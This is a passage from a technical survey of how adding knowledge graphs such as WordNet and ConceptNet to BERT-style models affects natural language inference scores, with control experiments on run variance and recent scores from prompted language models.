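where $L_i$ and $R_i$ are matrices the head learns, $d$ is the length of the vectors they produce, and $B_i$ is 1 if WordNet lists relation $i$ for the two words and 0 otherwise. For their smaller models, Li and Sethy set $b$ to 10, which multiplies a related pair's unnormalized weight by about 22,000. The head then looks almost only at words with its relation. Later layers can tell from which head a signal came whether the words are, say, antonyms or synonyms, so the type of relation survives without any new parameters.

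They first tried this on a model of about 9 million parameters without BERT's pretraining. Its accuracy on the one-word test rose from 54.1% to 79.4%, and on SNLI from 87.2% to 88.5%. BERT had less to gain:

| Model and training data | One-word test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 91.1 → 94.1 | 90.5 → 90.1 | – |
| BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 93.2 → 93.9 | 90.2 → 90.6 | 83.3 → 83.0 |

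Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without and with WordNet.

On the one-word test, BERT without WordNet was more accurate than any of the smaller models tested with it. Adding WordNet brought BERT up to the estimated human accuracy of 94.1%. Adding MultiNLI's training pairs instead raised BERT's accuracy from 91.1% to 93.2%, more than two thirds of the gain from WordNet. When BERT had already been trained on those pairs, WordNet added 0.7 points.

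Li and Sethy also tested what happens when a model has the facts during training but not afterwards, or the reverse. They used a small model without pretraining for this:

| WordNet in training | WordNet at test time | SNLI | One-word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.5% | 81.3% |
| Yes | No | 79.6% | 57.2% |
| No | Yes | 84.6% | 51.0% |
| No | No | 87.4% | 48.2% |

Removing the facts after training lowered SNLI accuracy by almost nine points, although adding them had raised it by only 1.1. Weissenborn and colleagues had seen the same dependence with ConceptNet sentences.

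Yang and colleagues use WordNet's five numbers in three places in BERT. In the upper six layers, they raise the attention weight $a$ between two words to $a + a\,\bar{e}$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the pair's five numbers. Wheat and corn have a single 1 among the five, so their weight rises by 20%, a much smaller change than in Li and Sethy's model. The same layers also get an extra attention step over features that a convolutional network extracts from the relations. Finally, an added layer uses the relations just before the classifier.

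They then added ConceptNet wherever WordNet had no entry for a pair. To fit its relations into the same five numbers, they treated IsA, PartOf and MadeOf as links to a more general word, and HasA as a link to a more specific one. This treats "a wheel is part of a car" like "a poodle is a kind of dog". The five numbers cannot represent relations such as UsedFor, CapableOf and Causes. So they used ConceptNet as a bigger dictionary and left out most of what people would call commonsense.

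| | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched | One-word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.6% | 84.6% | 83.4% | 94.7% |
| BERT and WordNet | 90.9% | 84.7% | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| BERT, WordNet and ConceptNet | 91.0% | 84.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

Adding ConceptNet to WordNet raised scores by only 0 to 0.2 points, even though ConceptNet supplied 18,625 antonym pairs compared with WordNet's 6,617. The final layer alone, using only WordNet, scored 95.6% on the one-word test, slightly more than all three components together. Differences of this size may be due to chance.

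The gap between BERT with and without WordNet grew as the researchers reduced the training data, as it had for KIM. Accuracy also rose with the share of WordNet they included, and rose faster when training pairs were scarce.

The pairs that only the augmented model got right include one that contrasts a man playing an electric guitar on stage with a man playing a banjo on the floor, and one that contrasts a woman sipping wine with a woman sipping vodka. Yang and colleagues suggest that such contrasts are too rare in text for BERT to learn.

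BERT alone scores 91.1% on the one-word test in Li and Sethy's experiment, about 93% when calculated from the recalls that Li, Zhu and colleagues report, and 94.7% in Yang and colleagues' table. This range is wider than the largest gain from WordNet.

### Facts written as sentences

A pretrained language model can read a fact as ordinary text, so it needs no separate knowledge graph embeddings. Gajbhiye, Al Moubayed and Bradley (2021) used this in *ExBERT* to replace most of the components of BiCAM, their earlier system.

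ExBERT finds every triple whose head contains a word from the premise and writes it as a sentence, such as "public speaking is a speaking". BERT then produces a vector for each of these sentences and for each group of two, three or four neighbouring words in the premise. For every group, and once for the whole premise, ExBERT keeps the fact with the most similar vector. It does the same for the hypothesis. This favours facts that fit the context, whereas BiCAM matched words by their spelling.

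A second copy of BERT, which trains along with the rest, encodes the two sentences and the selected facts. Each word of the sentences attends to the facts, which gives a summary $C_{ext}$ of the relevant ones. A parallel step produces a summary $C_{cls}$ of the sentences themselves, and the model mixes the two:

$$M = A\,C_{ext} + B\,C_{cls}, \qquad A + B = 1$$

The learned weights $A$ and $B$ let the model rely less on the facts where they don't help. The model adds $M$ to the word vectors before classification.

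ExBERT scored 91.5% on SNLI and 95.2% on SciTail with ConceptNet, and 95.9% on SciTail with Aristo Tuple, the graph of science facts. The best scores listed for BERT of the same size are 90.8% on SNLI and 92.5% on SciTail, so the gains appear to be 0.7 points on SNLI and up to 3.4 on SciTail.

Gajbhiye and colleagues took these baselines from other papers. They did not test ExBERT's own network, which has extra attention layers, pooling and a larger classifier, with the facts removed. MT-DNN, a text-only model of the same size trained on several language tasks together, reaches 94.1% on SciTail. That is much higher than the plain BERT baseline and cuts the gain from ConceptNet to 1.1 points. ExBERT's headline SNLI score, like BiCAM's, is the highest across different numbers of facts, in this case 11.

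Accuracy was 0.7 points higher with science facts than with general facts, a difference of about 15 test pairs. BiCAM had also done better with science facts in two comparisons, by 0.5 and 1.0 points. Three small differences in the same direction are better evidence than one, even if all three come from the same research group.

ExBERT looks up facts for each sentence pair. Lauscher, Majewska and colleagues (2020), in *Common Sense or World Knowledge?*, instead trained the network on ConceptNet beforehand. They turned the graph into text with random walks, which produced passages such as "alcoholism causes stigma. stigma is used in the context of christianity." More than 2 million walks gave about 34.6 million sentences.

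Further training on so much odd text could make BERT forget what it learned from normal text. To prevent this, they froze BERT's parameters and inserted small trainable modules, called adapters, into each layer:

$$\text{Adapter}(X) = X + f(X W_d + b_d)\,W_u + b_u$$

$X$ contains the layer's word vectors, $W_d$ compresses each from 768 numbers to 64, $f$ is a nonlinear function and $W_u$ expands the result again. The researchers first trained only the adapters, by having the model predict hidden words in the ConceptNet text, and then fine-tuned the model on each task as usual. They trained another set of adapters on the original sentences from Open Mind Common Sense.

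All four versions scored between 83.9% and 84.4% on MultiNLI's matched test, slightly below BERT's 84.6%. On RTE, a GLUE task based on the early entailment challenges, the ConceptNet version improved from 66.4% to 69.7% after 50,000 training steps and then dropped to 64.1% after 100,000.

GLUE also includes a small diagnostic set of inference pairs, with labels for the kind of knowledge each requires. These scores are Matthews correlations, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

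| Model | Common sense | World knowledge | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.0 | 10.3 | 15.1 |
| Open Mind adapters, 25,000 steps | 28.5 | 25.3 | 31.4 |
| Open Mind adapters, 100,000 steps | 24.5 | 17.3 | 22.3 |
| ConceptNet adapters, 50,000 steps | 25.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 |
| ConceptNet adapters, 100,000 steps | 24.4 | 25.6 | 36.5 |

All four versions improved on world knowledge and named entities, and all four got worse on common sense. This surprised Lauscher and colleagues, since both sources have a reputation for commonsense knowledge. They examined the pairs and found that "common sense" means something different in ConceptNet than in the diagnostic set. ConceptNet mostly offers what the diagnostic set calls world knowledge, for example that Stockholm is part of Sweden or that a roadster is a car.

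The commonsense pairs need longer reasoning. In one, a man "deceitfully proclaimed" that this was all he ever really wanted, and the hypothesis is that he was satisfied. A reader has to infer that the man was lying about what he wanted, and no triple links those words to that conclusion.

The scores move by up to ten points between two stages of the same training, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little, but their direction is the same in all four versions. *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection* (2022) later reported that similar adapters helped language models complete ConceptNet facts. Evidently, a model can store such facts without benefiting from them on MultiNLI.

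### Learning a rule from a few hundred examples

InferBert, the model introduced in *Teach the Rules, Provide the Facts* (Rozen, Amar and colleagues, 2021), learns inference rules from examples and looks up facts at test time. For example, a model might learn from training pairs that eating a banana entails eating a fruit. To conclude that someone who saw a pangolin saw an animal, it needs the same rule and one new fact, that a pangolin is an animal.

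InferBert learns two vectors for each relation, one for the head's position and one for the tail's, but none for individual entities. When a database links a word in the premise to one in the hypothesis, it adds these vectors to the two words' representations between BERT's first and second layers. Every pair with a hypernym link therefore receives the same two vectors, whichever words are involved.

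Rozen and colleagues built four challenge sets of 1,004 to 1,374 pairs each, on hypernyms, US locations, colours, and the home countries of companies. They took premises from MultiNLI and swapped in a new entity. For example, one premise mentions forms on the website of Emporis, a German company. Crowd workers wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral hypothesis that mention Germany. Replacing Germany with France gave three more hypotheses, which an annotator labelled. No target entity appears in both the training and test pairs. The comparison models are BERT and two models that use outside facts. KnowBert has stored vectors for entities, and K-BERT inserts facts into the input as text.

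| Model | Hypernyms | Locations | Colours | Countries | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.7% | 68.3% | 58.5% | 69.1% | 83.4% |
| KnowBert | 66.7% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 70.6% | 82.3% |
| K-BERT | 68.3% | 67.6% | 56.6% | 71.4% | 83.2% |
| InferBert | 82.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% | 88.9% | 82.3% |

All four models trained on the challenge pairs as well as MultiNLI. K-BERT had access to the same facts as InferBert but gained almost nothing, so in this comparison how the facts were supplied mattered more than whether a model had them. KnowBert lacked some of the facts about colours and countries. When the researchers replaced the test entities with ones from the training pairs, KnowBert's score rose to 74.0% on hypernyms and 83.5% on locations, while InferBert's hardly changed. This supports their view that KnowBert had learned about particular entities, while InferBert had learned about the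 relation.

InferBert's gain over BERT, between 13.5 and 19.8 points, is far too large to be chance, even on test sets of 230 to 318 pairs. But some of it may come from how the pairs were made. Half of the hypotheses were designed to have no matching fact in the database, and in the Emporis example all three of these are neutral. If most such hypotheses are neutral, a missing mark is a strong hint that the answer is neutral, and always answering neutral would score about 67%, close to BERT's score. In ordinary text, a missing mark often means only that the database has a gap.

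The sets also test knowledge that MultiNLI rarely requires. Rozen and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.05% of MultiNLI's pairs involve locations in this way. On MultiNLI, InferBert scored 1.1 points below a BERT model given the same extra training, and 2.3 points below BERT's original score.

### The gains side by side

| Test | Model | Source of facts | BERT alone | With facts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
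| MultiNLI, matched | ERNIE | Wikidata | 84.6 | 84.0 | −0.6 |
| | Adapters, 50,000 steps | ConceptNet | 84.6 | 84.2 | −0.4 |
| | Li and Sethy | WordNet | 83.3 | 83.0 | −0.3 |
| | InferBert | WordNet, Wikidata | 83.4 | 82.3 | −1.1 |
| | ERNIE-NLI | ConceptNet, PPDB | 83.9 | 84.2 | +0.3 |
| | Yang and colleagues | WordNet, ConceptNet | 84.6 | 84.9 | +0.3 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | ERNIE | Wikidata | 83.4 | 83.2 | −0.2 |
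| | Adapters, 50,000 steps | ConceptNet | 83.4 | 83.3 | −0.1 |
| | Yang and colleagues | WordNet, ConceptNet | 83.4 | 84.3 | +0.9 |
| SNLI | Li and Sethy | WordNet | 90.5 | 90.1 | −0.4 |
| | Yang and colleagues | WordNet, ConceptNet | 90.6 | 91.0 | +0.4 |
| | ExBERT | ConceptNet | 90.8 | 91.5 | +0.7 |
| SciTail | ExBERT | ConceptNet | 92.5 | 95.2 | +2.7 |
| | ExBERT | Aristo Tuple | 92.5 | 95.9 | +3.4 |
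| One-word test | Li and Sethy, trained on SNLI | WordNet | 91.1 | 94.1 | +3.0 |
| | Li and Sethy, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | WordNet | 93.2 | 93.9 | +0.7 |
| | Yang and colleagues | WordNet, ConceptNet | 94.7 | 95.3 | +0.6 |
| InferBert's four sets | InferBert | WordNet, Wikidata | 58.5 to 69.1 | 72.0 to 88.9 | +13.5 to +19.8 |

Accuracies are in per cent. The ERNIE-NLI and InferBert scores on MultiNLI come from development pairs.

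On MultiNLI, adding the facts lowered accuracy in six of the nine comparisons and never raised it by a full point. Losses occurred with Wikidata, WordNet and ConceptNet, so the source made no visible difference. Gains on SNLI were also below one point. The largest, ExBERT's, was measured against a baseline from another group's experiments, as were its gains on SciTail.

WordNet had helped most on the one-word test, where KIM scored 17.9 points higher than ESIM. With BERT as the base model, the gain fell to at most 3.0 points, and to less than one point when BERT had more training pairs or a higher starting score. InferBert's gains are large because its test pairs depend on a specific fact about an entity the model did not see in training, and the program supplies that fact.

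Meanwhile, bigger pretrained models were improving on MultiNLI much faster than any graph could improve BERT. Bauer and colleagues note that by 2021, the 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5 had reached 92.2% on the MultiNLI test set. That version has about a hundred times as many parameters as the BERT used in most of these experiments.

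## 2020–2023: tests of whether models used the added knowledge

A knowledge-augmented model differs from its base model in more than the facts it receives, so a higher score doesn't show that the facts helped. It usually has extra layers and parameters, which might raise accuracy even if the triples were nonsense. It is also trained separately, and two training runs of the same model score differently because the starting weights and the order of the training pairs are random. The facts can also reveal the label even if the model ignores what they state. In InferBert's challenge sets, the lack of a matching fact probably indicated the neutral label.

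Control experiments can separate these explanations. Several groups ran them between 2020 and 2023, mostly on question answering and tasks about names rather than on natural language inference.

### What each control rules out

Running the same network without a knowledge graph shows how much the extra layers contribute. Weissenborn and colleagues did this in 2017, and the result was clearest with a simple recurrent network as the base model, which scored 70.0% on MultiNLI's matched development pairs. Letting it update its word vectors from the two sentences alone raised the score to 75.3%, and adding ConceptNet facts raised it to 76.8%. So 5.3 points of the 6.8-point gain came without any ConceptNet facts.

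Changing the facts while keeping everything else tests whether their content matters. Suppose that a program retrieves (tinsel, IsA, decoration) for the pair about the Christmas tree. These invented examples show what the model would receive instead:

| Control | Example | What the model still has |
|---|---|---|
| Random triple | (piano, UsedFor, music) | A true fact, but about something else |
| Shuffled concepts | (tinsel, IsA, cereal) | The same relations and number of facts, but false ones |
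| Shuffled relations | (tinsel, Antonym, decoration) | Which words the graph links, but not how |
| Noise | Random numbers | An input of the same size with no facts in it |

*The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes two ways to shuffle the concepts in a knowledge graph. One re-pairs all the heads and tails at random. The other repeatedly picks two triples and swaps their tails, so every concept keeps its original number of links. The second method rules out the possibility that a model benefits just from knowing which concepts are well connected. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on generating scientific hypotheses, shuffles the relation labels to test whether a model needs more than the list of concepts.

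Shuffling the relations would be especially informative for inference, because synonyms and antonyms both link a word in the premise to one in the hypothesis but suggest opposite labels.

Changing the added facts only at test time shows whether a trained model depends on them, but it can exaggerate their value, as it did with Li and Sethy's small model. To measure what correct facts add, a researcher has to train one model with them and another with random or shuffled facts.

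### How much identical models differ

Repeated training runs show how large a gain has to be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Accuracy on the development pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, a difference of 1.2 points, which is larger than any gain or loss from adding facts to BERT on MultiNLI.

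Scores on challenge sets can vary much more. The same 100 models scored between 0% and 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, where the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor".

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run labels pair $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Over many runs, the variance of accuracy on $N$ pairs is

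$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \text{Var}(C_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)\Big)$$

If the model's errors on different pairs are unrelated, the second sum is close to zero and the score on a large test set varies little between runs. But challenge sets often contain many pairs built in the same way, so a run that gets one wrong tends to get hundreds wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained each model ten times and found a gap of about ten points between the best and worst runs on the numerical part of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. Scores on SNLI and MultiNLI were stable.

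Scores on Glockner and colleagues' one-word test, where WordNet had helped most, varied by an intermediate amount. After adjusting for the size of the test sets, Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's standard deviation on it was 1.43 times that on MultiNLI, and ESIM's was 3.84 times. McCoy and colleagues' range implies a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point for BERT on MultiNLI, which would make it roughly 0.4 points on the one-word test. By that estimate, chance is unlikely to explain the 3.0 points that BERT gained from WordNet in one experiment, but it could explain the gains of 0.6 and 0.7 points in two others.

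### Models that also explain their answers

Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, compared several sources of knowledge on inference itself. They used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people explained each label in a sentence or two. Their base model combines ESIM's alignment step with BERT's word vectors and also generates an explanation.

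They added knowledge in three ways. The first used COMET, a language model fine-tuned to complete ConceptNet triples. Given "is walking in the snow" and the relation HasA, it produces "effect of freeze". For each sentence, the program generates phrases for 15 relations, keeps the phrase closest to the sentence for each relation, and averages the kept phrases into one vector.

Another version changes the attention between the two sentences using word vectors that draw on ConceptNet. Two words get more attention if their vectors are similar or opposite. This helps the model identify which words to compare but not how they are related.

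The third source was the language model GPT-2. Schuff and colleagues fine-tuned one version to write the label and then the explanation, and another to write them in the reverse order. They also combined the label predictions of five models by vote: the base model, three versions with ConceptNet-based knowledge, and the label-first GPT-2 version.

In the table below, BLEU measures how many word sequences the model's explanation shares with the human one. The last four columns show accuracy on the stress tests, which the models had not trained on.

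| Model | Label accuracy | BLEU | All stress tests | Antonyms | Numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.2% | 19.7 | 56.9% | 37.9% | 32.2% | 52.0% |
| With COMET | 89.0% | 18.8 | 57.1% | 34.5% | 35.5% | 52.9% |
| With ConceptNet attention | 89.0% | 20.1 | 57.1% | 32.5% | 40.3% | 53.4% |
| With both | 89.1% | 19.7 | 56.3% | 44.4% | 34.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-2, label first | 89.7% | 26.9 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 28.8% | 42.8% |
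| GPT-2, explanation first | 87.9% | 21.7 | 52.7% | 51.8% | 31.3% | 38.4% |
| Vote of five models | 90.2% | 27.1 | 59.2% | 38.0% | 34.0% | 52.5% |

No version with ConceptNet-based knowledge predicted labels better than the base model. Schuff and colleagues conclude that external knowledge can raise label accuracy, but they base this on the results from GPT-2 and from voting. The base model already had BERT's knowledge, and voting often raises accuracy even when all the models have the same information.

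The stress tests give no clear support to ConceptNet either. If it supplied word relations that the base model lacked, the gain should appear first on antonyms. Yet each method alone lowered the antonym score, by 3.4 and 5.4 points, while the two together raised it by 6.5. Attention with ConceptNet vectors gained eight points on numbers, but Zhou and colleagues saw a ten-point spread between identical models on that test. Schuff and colleagues trained each of these models with five random seeds and reported the median one by label accuracy. This makes the label scores fairly reliable, but not the stress test scores, which can vary a lot between models with the same label accuracy.

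GPT-2 did best on antonyms but was worse than the base model on numbers and negation. Its scores on numbers were below one third, the accuracy expected from guessing randomly among three labels.

### How people rated the explanations

Schuff and colleagues then asked crowd workers to judge the output of seven models, as well as the labels and explanations in the dataset. They chose 100 sentence pairs, half needing little outside knowledge and half needing a lot. For each output, five workers said whether the label was correct, whether the explanation was correct and grammatical, and whether it included the commonsense knowledge needed to answer. The researchers discarded the 31% of responses that workers submitted in under five minutes.

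The ratings showed few statistically significant differences between the models. For labels, there were none. For commonsense knowledge and grammar, the type of model had some effect overall, but no two models differed significantly. For the correctness of explanations, a version of the vote that ignores models whose explanations don't fit their labels differed significantly from the base model and from the model with both ConceptNet methods, but no other pair differed significantly. WT5, a fine-tuned language model with 11 billion parameters, had the best automatic scores, with 92.3% on labels and a BLEU of 29.0, but its ratings were not significantly better than any other model's.

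Workers also gave the dataset's own labels the lowest ratings, and the human explanations ranked in the lower half. Either the dataset contains many doubtful answers or the ratings were too noisy to show differences in quality. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to have lowered the ratings, since workers accepted labels and explanations more often on the pairs that needed more outside knowledge.

Schuff and colleagues call the gap between scores and ratings alarming. It is less surprising for labels, because the models differed by about three points in accuracy, or about three of the 100 pairs, and a study of this size could easily miss that. It is more striking for explanations, where BLEU differed by up to ten points.

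A model can predict the correct label but generate a poor explanation for it. In one example, the premise describes a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by. The hypothesis describes him performing a mime act while angry people glare at him. All the models predicted contradiction, but the one with ConceptNet attention generated the explanation "people can not be playing and angry at the same time", which is false and compares the wrong words.

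### Damaging ConceptNet in question answering

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether models need the graph to be correct. They used multiple-choice question answering rather than inference, with two models, RN and MHGRN, that combine BERT's vector for a question and an answer with a vector computed from ConceptNet. They trained each model on the real graph, froze its weights, and tested it again after changing every triple in the graph.

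| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA: RN | CommonsenseQA: MHGRN | OpenBookQA: RN | OpenBookQA: MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Real ConceptNet | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between triples | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Tails replaced with unconnected concepts | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten triples deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
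| Wrong relations chosen by a learning program | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Graph's vector replaced with zeros | 53.1% | 54.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the models kept nearly all of their gain when only ten ConceptNet triples were left, and more than half of it when zeros replaced the graph's vector. The facts available at test time can't explain the gain that remained after they were removed. Training alongside a graph component may have improved how the rest of the model handled the text.

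On CommonsenseQA, simple damage to the graph eliminated the gain, so the models did depend on the graph's content there. The graph is unusually relevant to these questions because their writers started from ConceptNet's concepts and relations.

Raman and colleagues also trained a program to replace relations in the graph with implausible ones while keeping the model's accuracy as high as possible. The altered graph preserved slightly more than half of the gain on CommonsenseQA. This shows that a graph that makes little sense to people can still help a model, although a program had to search for such a graph.

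They also asked three people to rate the graph paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily on questions it answered correctly. Even with the real graph, the average rating for relevance to the question was only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters agreed only slightly (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.19), but the low ratings are a reason not to treat such paths as explanations.

### Counting links

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined graph neural networks for the same kind of question answering. Much like the graph component of KES, these networks pass vectors along the links between concepts. Using a method that removes unneeded weights during training, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that they could discard the vectors describing the concepts without losing accuracy, but that the information about the types of links was much harder to remove.

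They then built a far simpler model, the Graph Soft Counter. It gives each link a single number between 0 and 1, which depends only on the type of relation and on whether each concept comes from the question, the answer or elsewhere. It sums these numbers over two rounds and adds the total to the language model's score for that answer. It has about 3,000 parameters, while the networks it replaces have 547,000 to 2.8 million.

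| Model | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no graph | 68.7% | 0.6 |
| With MHGRN | 71.1% | 0.8 |
| With QA-GNN, the best earlier network | 73.4% | 0.9 |
| With exact counts of each type of link | 74.1% | 0.1 |
| With the Graph Soft Counter | 74.5% | 0.4 |

On the official test set, the counter's lead over QA-GNN shrank to 0.1 points, so the two are best treated as equal. Either way, reaching the larger networks' scores did not require combining facts into chains of reasoning.

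ConceptNet was still useful. The counter, which counted links in the real graph, gained almost six points over RoBERTa. An answer that has many links to the question's concepts is more likely to be right, and a person would also use that as a clue. The model doesn't need information about which concepts the links join.

### How much knowledge a model absorbs

Some methods put the facts into a language model during training, so there may be no separate graph to damage afterwards. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, tried to measure which facts such models had absorbed. They studied ERNIE, which scores about as well as BERT on MultiNLI, and K-Adapter, which adds three layers to RoBERTa. Both learn facts from Wikidata.

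Their method compares each concept's vector in the original language model, $x_i$, with its vector in the enhanced one. Between two small networks, it computes

$$\text{GC}(x_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} a_{ij}\, W x_j\Big)$$

where $N(i)$ contains the concept's neighbours in the graph, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one. A large weight on a neighbour means that the concept's new vector depends on it, and Hou and colleagues counted a triple as absorbed if its weight was above 0.1.

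By this measure, both models absorbed only about 20% to 30% of the triples. K-Adapter absorbed fewer than 0.01% of those giving dates of birth or death. The models were no more likely to absorb a fact that appeared in more sentences (the correlation was almost exactly zero).

Hou and colleagues then retrained the models on only the facts that the method had marked as absorbed, and tested them on entity typing, the task of deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. With only about 10% of its training text, K-Adapter's F-measure changed by 0.1 points or less on both datasets. ERNIE's rose by 1.4 points on one dataset and fell by 0.5 on the other. Most of the supplied knowledge therefore made no visible difference to the scores.

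When Hou and colleagues removed the test examples that involved facts ERNIE had absorbed, its F-measure fell by more than 20 points. This suggests that the absorbed facts mattered, but the remaining examples could also have been harder.

The figure of 20% to 30% depends on the threshold of 0.1, which was chosen by judgement. The method also ignores the types and directions of relations, so it can show that a model has connected "wheat" with "corn" but not whether the model treats them as alternatives, a distinction that inference usually depends on.

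### Random facts instead of matched ones

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023), Fu, Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of correct and incorrect facts. They fine-tuned five knowledge-augmented language models with facts matched to each text and with facts picked at random. They also tried pure noise with three of the models. They ran each version five times. The 12 datasets cover tasks such as finding names in medical text, entity typing and identifying the relation between two names, but not inference.

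| Task and model | Without facts | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity typing, ERNIE | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Medical names, K-BERT | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Relations between names (TACRED), ERNIE | 66.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 | – |
| Word senses, KnowBert | – | 69.5 | 69.3 | – |
| Relations between names (FewRel), BERT with WordNet concepts | 84.9 | 87.3 | 83.4 | – |

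The KnowBert scores are accuracies and the others are F-measures.

In the first four rows, random facts did about as well as matched ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the facts act as noise, which can improve training slightly by making a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. But they tested only fine-tuning. ERNIE had already learned from matched facts during pretraining, and using random facts in fine-tuning could not undo that.

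The last row is an exception. Fu and colleagues replaced the broad facts with short descriptions that included a general concept from WordNet, for example that Grumpy Cat is a cat and an animal. Matched facts then scored 3.9 points above random ones on FewRel but 2.5 points above BERT, because random concepts lowered the score below BERT's. They also found that the advantage of matched facts over random ones tended to shrink as they added more triples per name. Models seem to use a few well-chosen facts more easily than many loosely relevant ones.

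### What carries over to inference

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of matched triples with random or shuffled ones on SNLI, MultiNLI, SciTail or ANLI. The closest test is still by Weissenborn and colleagues, who swapped "synonym" and "antonym" in the facts given to the model. In one of their examples, the premise mentions net cost and the hypothesis gross cost. The model answered contradiction when the two words were given as antonyms and entailment when they were given as synonyms. This is good evidence that the model used the type of relation. But they made the swap only at test time, so the test doesn't show how much the facts improved the model.

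The doubts about network design also apply to ConSeqNet, KES and BiCAM. Like the models that Raman and colleagues tested, they compute a vector from the graph and pass it to a classifier along with the text's vector. If such a model can keep more than half of its gain in question answering when zeros replace the graph's vector, some of the gains on SciTail may also have had little to do with the facts in the graph.

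The counting result applies less well to inference. In multiple-choice questions, the answer with the most links to the question is often right. An inference model classifies a single hypothesis, and contradictions can have as many links to the premise as entailments do. To predict the label, the model needs at least the link types. Counting antonym links might still work well on SNLI.

Fu and colleagues' result probably applies best to models that, like ERNIE, receive broad facts about the things a sentence mentions. KIM and InferBert receive the relation between a particular word in the premise and one in the hypothesis. On the one-word test, that relation often determines the label, so replacing it with random relations would presumably remove much of KIM's 17.9-point gain, though perhaps not all of it, because a large share of the test's examples are contradictions.

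Such a control would need few runs on MultiNLI. If BERT's standard deviation there is about 0.25 points, a true difference of 0.3 points would be about twice its standard error after five runs with real triples and five with shuffled ones.

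## 2021–2026: commonsense pairs that large language models still misjudge

The models in the earlier sections learned inference from many thousands of labelled pairs. Researchers now often prompt a large language model instead, describing the task in words, sometimes with a few examples, and reading the label from its reply. The model gets no knowledge graph and relies on facts it learned in pretraining. By 2026 the best of these models correctly label most pairs that require everyday knowledge, and people disagree about the right label for many of the pairs the models still get wrong.

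### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, prompted eight language models in November 2026 without training them on the task, and compared them with fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa. They also built new pairs that none of the models could have seen. The premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid giveaway words, such as negations in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the pairs, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those where every label matched the intended one. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

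| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MultiNLI style | New pairs, no giveaway words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 98.2 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
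| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 77.9 | 98.2 | 93.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 |

Three prompted models slightly beat RoBERTa on MultiNLI. On ANLI, whose writers set out to fool earlier models, Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8-27B beat RoBERTa by about 20 points. Grok's scores come from only 400 pairs per dataset.

Models scored much higher on the new pairs than on MultiNLI, even those that did poorly on MultiNLI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained more than 20 points. Ignorance of everyday facts can't easily explain a gap that large. The new pairs are simpler, and the filter removed any pair on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. Most pairs were checked by only one volunteer, though, so some doubtful ones probably remain.

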